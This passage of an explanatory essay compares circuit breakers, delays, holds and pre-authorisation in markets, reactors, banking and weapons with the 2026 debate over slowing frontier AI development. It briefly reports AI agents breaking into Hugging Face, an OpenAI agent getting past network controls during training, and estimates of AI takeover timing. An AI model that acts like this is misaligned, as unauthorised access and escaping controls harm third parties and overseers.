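| Single share | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds. The band is usually 5% either side of the average over the past five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others | 5 minutes |
| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Whole market, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
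| Whole market, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |

Sandberg proposes a test for such triggers, which is that the measurement must be both necessary and sufficient for a break. A measurement that isn't sufficient raises false alarms, and one that isn't necessary misses real trouble.

The market-wide circuit breaker in force in 2010 did not halt trading during that year's flash crash. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell a little over 9%, and after 2:30 in the afternoon even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. Today's breaker would have halted trading, because its threshold is a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which was down 8.6% at its lowest point.

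The single-share rule caused false alarms on 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, when it halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so halts in those shares made the fund harder to price, and some halts prolonged the confusion they were meant to end.

A halt can also cause the event it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening. When trading resumed, people rushed to sell before the market closed, and the fall reached 7% within about two minutes. Regulators withdrew the rule that week.

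The American stock market's circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March it tripped one second after the market opened, and the S&P 500 still ended the day 12% lower. The 15-minute pause did not change people's minds because the bad news was real, but it gave them time to think before selling.

Sandberg warns that circuit breakers may let through anything their designers did not describe in advance, "creating a false sense of security". The same applies to breakers on AI agents. One triggered by superhuman speed would probably have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents averaged fewer than three actions a minute. A rule about unauthorised internet access would have caught them weeks earlier.

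Some exchanges delay every order instead of waiting for a trigger. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which together with other equipment delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX uses the time to update its own prices, so a faster trader cannot buy at a price that is already out of date. This reduces the reward for being fast, but it gives nobody time to approve a trade, because a human reaction takes about 700 times as long as the delay.

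The economist Eric Budish and two colleagues proposed a stronger version in 2015, in which exchanges would collect orders and match them together, for instance every tenth of a second. A trader one millisecond faster than her rivals would then gain only when news arrived in the last millisecond before a match, or about 1% of the time. If firms no longer profited from being milliseconds faster, regulators could lengthen the interval with less resistance.

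### Building in slack

Engineers can give people time by building a reserve into the system:

*time gained = size of the reserve ÷ rate at which the system uses it up*

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because fragments of split atoms continue to decay. Over the first half hour, the heat averages roughly 2% of full power, or 60 megawatts for a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. Boiling away a tonne of water absorbs about 2.3 gigajoules, so boiling nearly 50 tonnes can carry off half an hour's heat. If the water flows in by itself, the operators can spend that time working out what went wrong.

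The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association's 2014 reference levels for existing reactors require automatic or passive equipment to keep the reactor safe for 30 minutes after an accident begins, without any action by operators. The plant's owner must justify any exception. The AP1000, a newer American design, aims for 72 hours, using water that flows down from a tank above the reactor.

This slack costs money for tanks and pumps that a plant may never need, and automatic equipment sometimes shuts down a healthy reactor. Operators can also waste the time. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Less than three minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and the other down, because an instrument reading led them to think the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted. A 30-minute rule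 lets operators wait before acting, but it does not stop them from acting at once.

Banks make more time for approval by holding payments. Since October 2024, a British bank that has good reason to suspect fraud may delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit. Honest customers bear most of the harm from these delays, because they may miss a deadline on a house purchase.

A hold helps only if someone is on duty to review the action before it expires. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They did this on a Thursday night, as the weekend in Bangladesh began, so a 24-hour hold would have expired on Friday, while the Dhaka office was closed. By the time staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, the New York Fed had closed for its own weekend,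 and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the stolen money had gone. The New York Fed stopped most of the transfers, but the thieves got away with $81 million.

Staged release does the same for software, and it would have spared most of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed. It works less well against rare faults. Suppose 10,000 of a million users get an update in the first stage. If a fault affects one computer in 100, the company will certainly see it. If it affects one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the first users will have it, and the fault will then affect about 100 people in the full release. A fault that appears only on a certain date, or only when an attacker triggers it, is more dangerous because it can get through and harm everyone.

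### Acting first and undoing later

When an action is easy to reverse, people can let it happen and decide afterwards. For example, a person can restore a file from a recycle bin after deleting it. Gmail instead delays the action, holding an e-mail for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "Send" so that the user can cancel it before it is sent.

An undo period gives the user only a veto if the action stands when nobody responds. It comes closer to approval if silence cancels the action. Routers made by Juniper, a maker of network equipment, have a command that applies new settings and then restores the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. Engineers need it because a wrong setting can cut off their own connection to the router, leaving them unable to correct the mistake.

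An AI that guards a network could work in the same way. It would cut off a suspect computer at once and reconnect it after 30 minutes unless a person agreed to keep it off. The first half hour would need no approval, but anything longer would. If wrongly cutting off a computer for half an hour costs $1,000 and leaving an intruder connected costs $200,000, acting first is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real intruder is above about 0.5%. But if no one answers at night, the computer reconnects with the intruder still on it. If that is worse than keeping an innocent customer offline until morning, the company should let the disconnection stand and accept that its staff then have only a veto.

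Undoing an action does not undo what other people have done in response. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 that afternoon. A trader who had bought shares at a very low price and sold them a minute later at a more normal one could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and so owe shares he did not have. The staff report noted that uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled can discourage people from buying in a crisis. If an AI publishes a customer's medical records and deletes them an hour later, anyone who read them in the meantime will still know what was in them.

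### Weapons that fire on standing orders

When none of these methods gives enough time, people can consent in advance. For example, a ship's radar 15 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away, because the Earth curves. The crew then has at most 84 seconds to stop a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can therefore find, track and fire at such missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic.

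The US Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks are exempt from that review if they do not select people as targets. Designers must also limit how long and over what area a weapon may fight. Beyond those limits, the weapon must stop or get further input from its operator before continuing.

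In 2003 the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, killed three allied airmen in Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot unit near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a raid and killed both its crew. The system's computer had labelled the descending aircraft an anti-radar missile. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the criteria for this label were too broad and that the unit lacked some of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft. The Patriot's crew made the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little information besides the label.

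On 2 April the Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a command post saw what appeared to be an incoming missile and told a unit to ready its launchers. The order was meant to prepare for a decision about firing, but the unit's system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The 2003 Iraq war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile and wrongly labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. In a war with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it would probably make no false labels. In the 2003 war, coalition aircraft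 flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired about a dozen ballistic missiles, so the same computer would produce about four false labels for every twelve correct ones.

With pre-authorisation, a person decides earlier, when less is known. The people who wrote the Patriot's criteria had years to think, but only the crew, who had a minute, knew which war they were in. Time limits on standing orders help, because officers who have to renew an order every day can take account of what happened the day before. Each renewal takes time, though, and if nothing has changed for months, officers may sign it without thinking.

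### Why rivals skip the wait

A delay that would benefit everyone may still fail, because whoever doesn't wait gains an advantage. Suppose two companies sell competing AI services, and each can either review new versions for a month or release them at once. The table shows one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars. If both skip the review, they split the market as before but pay for more accidents.

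| | Rival reviews | Rival skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| **Company reviews** | 50 | 20 |
| **Company skips the review** | 80 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by skipping the review. The same is true for the rival, so both skip it and earn $40 million each when they could have earned $50 million. A fine of more than $30 million for skipping would make the review worthwhile for both. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $60 million. A shared delay therefore works only if someone can check that the others are keeping to it. Exchanges can do this easily because they run the computers on which everyone trades.

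Sandberg describes the same pressure in AI development. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to cut safety work, and they cut more of it when they know more about one another's progress. He adds that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, so fast systems have a reason to deal with each other and avoid people.

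The pressure is weaker when speed brings little reward, as in a laboratory where the cells need five days anyway. It is also weaker when customers value the delay. IEX has kept its fibre coil for a decade, while NYSE American, a smaller exchange that copied the idea in 2017, dropped it two years later.

### Slowing down a whole industry

In 2026 the leading AI companies faced this problem together, in the time between model generations when people have to decide whether a new model is safe to use or release. By mid-August, an open letter from employees of these companies had made "pacing the frontier" a common phrase. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

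In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no such formal agreement.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one at Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He thought "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

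Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. The evaluators would do the job of the inspectors in the example above. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between competing companies would be legally difficult without government support.

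President Trump rejected an AI slowdown. Two days after the essay, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his view that whoever wins with AI wins. On 26 September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and gave America's lead over China as the reason, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as exaggerated or self-serving, and that Congress remained divided.

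Others besides his allies also suspected self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A rule that freezes everyone's position suits the leader. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it does not show that the rule is wrong.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes Trump's assumption that China would carry on at full speed while America waited. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, their Chinese rivals would wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would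 reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and they would no longer apply if Chinese companies stopped needing to follow American ones.

In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got past its network controls during training, but releases soon resumed. Anthropic announced two new models on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models and Google had released Gemini Neon.

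On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and put off the general release of some advanced models. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and that the company used the training delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

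Such a wait slows progress more when each new model speeds up research more. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. A 14-day wait then reduces the company's progress by about 3%, and a 90-day wait reduces it by 17%. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the reductions would be 8% and 50%. The rule therefore has little effect on AI development until AI contributes substantially to it. Evaluators can use the wait to examine the model.

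In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to make such measures law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he thinks self-regulation fails because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He would also let regulators block a model that passes set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he does not suggest specific levels.

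OpenAI has proposed a measurement for a threshold of this kind. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to stop at an agreed level of *perplexity* until they can monitor their models properly. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. This is a circuit breaker for an industry, and it does poorly on Sandberg's test. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not directly track the tasks people care about, and better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. No company has yet agreed to a specific limit.

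Others think the proposed delays are far too short. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to audit how companies use their computers and cap the share that goes to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone an explosive acceleration by about a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. Their colleague Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he believes making the risk very small would take many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter, he thinks a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

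No such agreement exists. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). A day later he said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).
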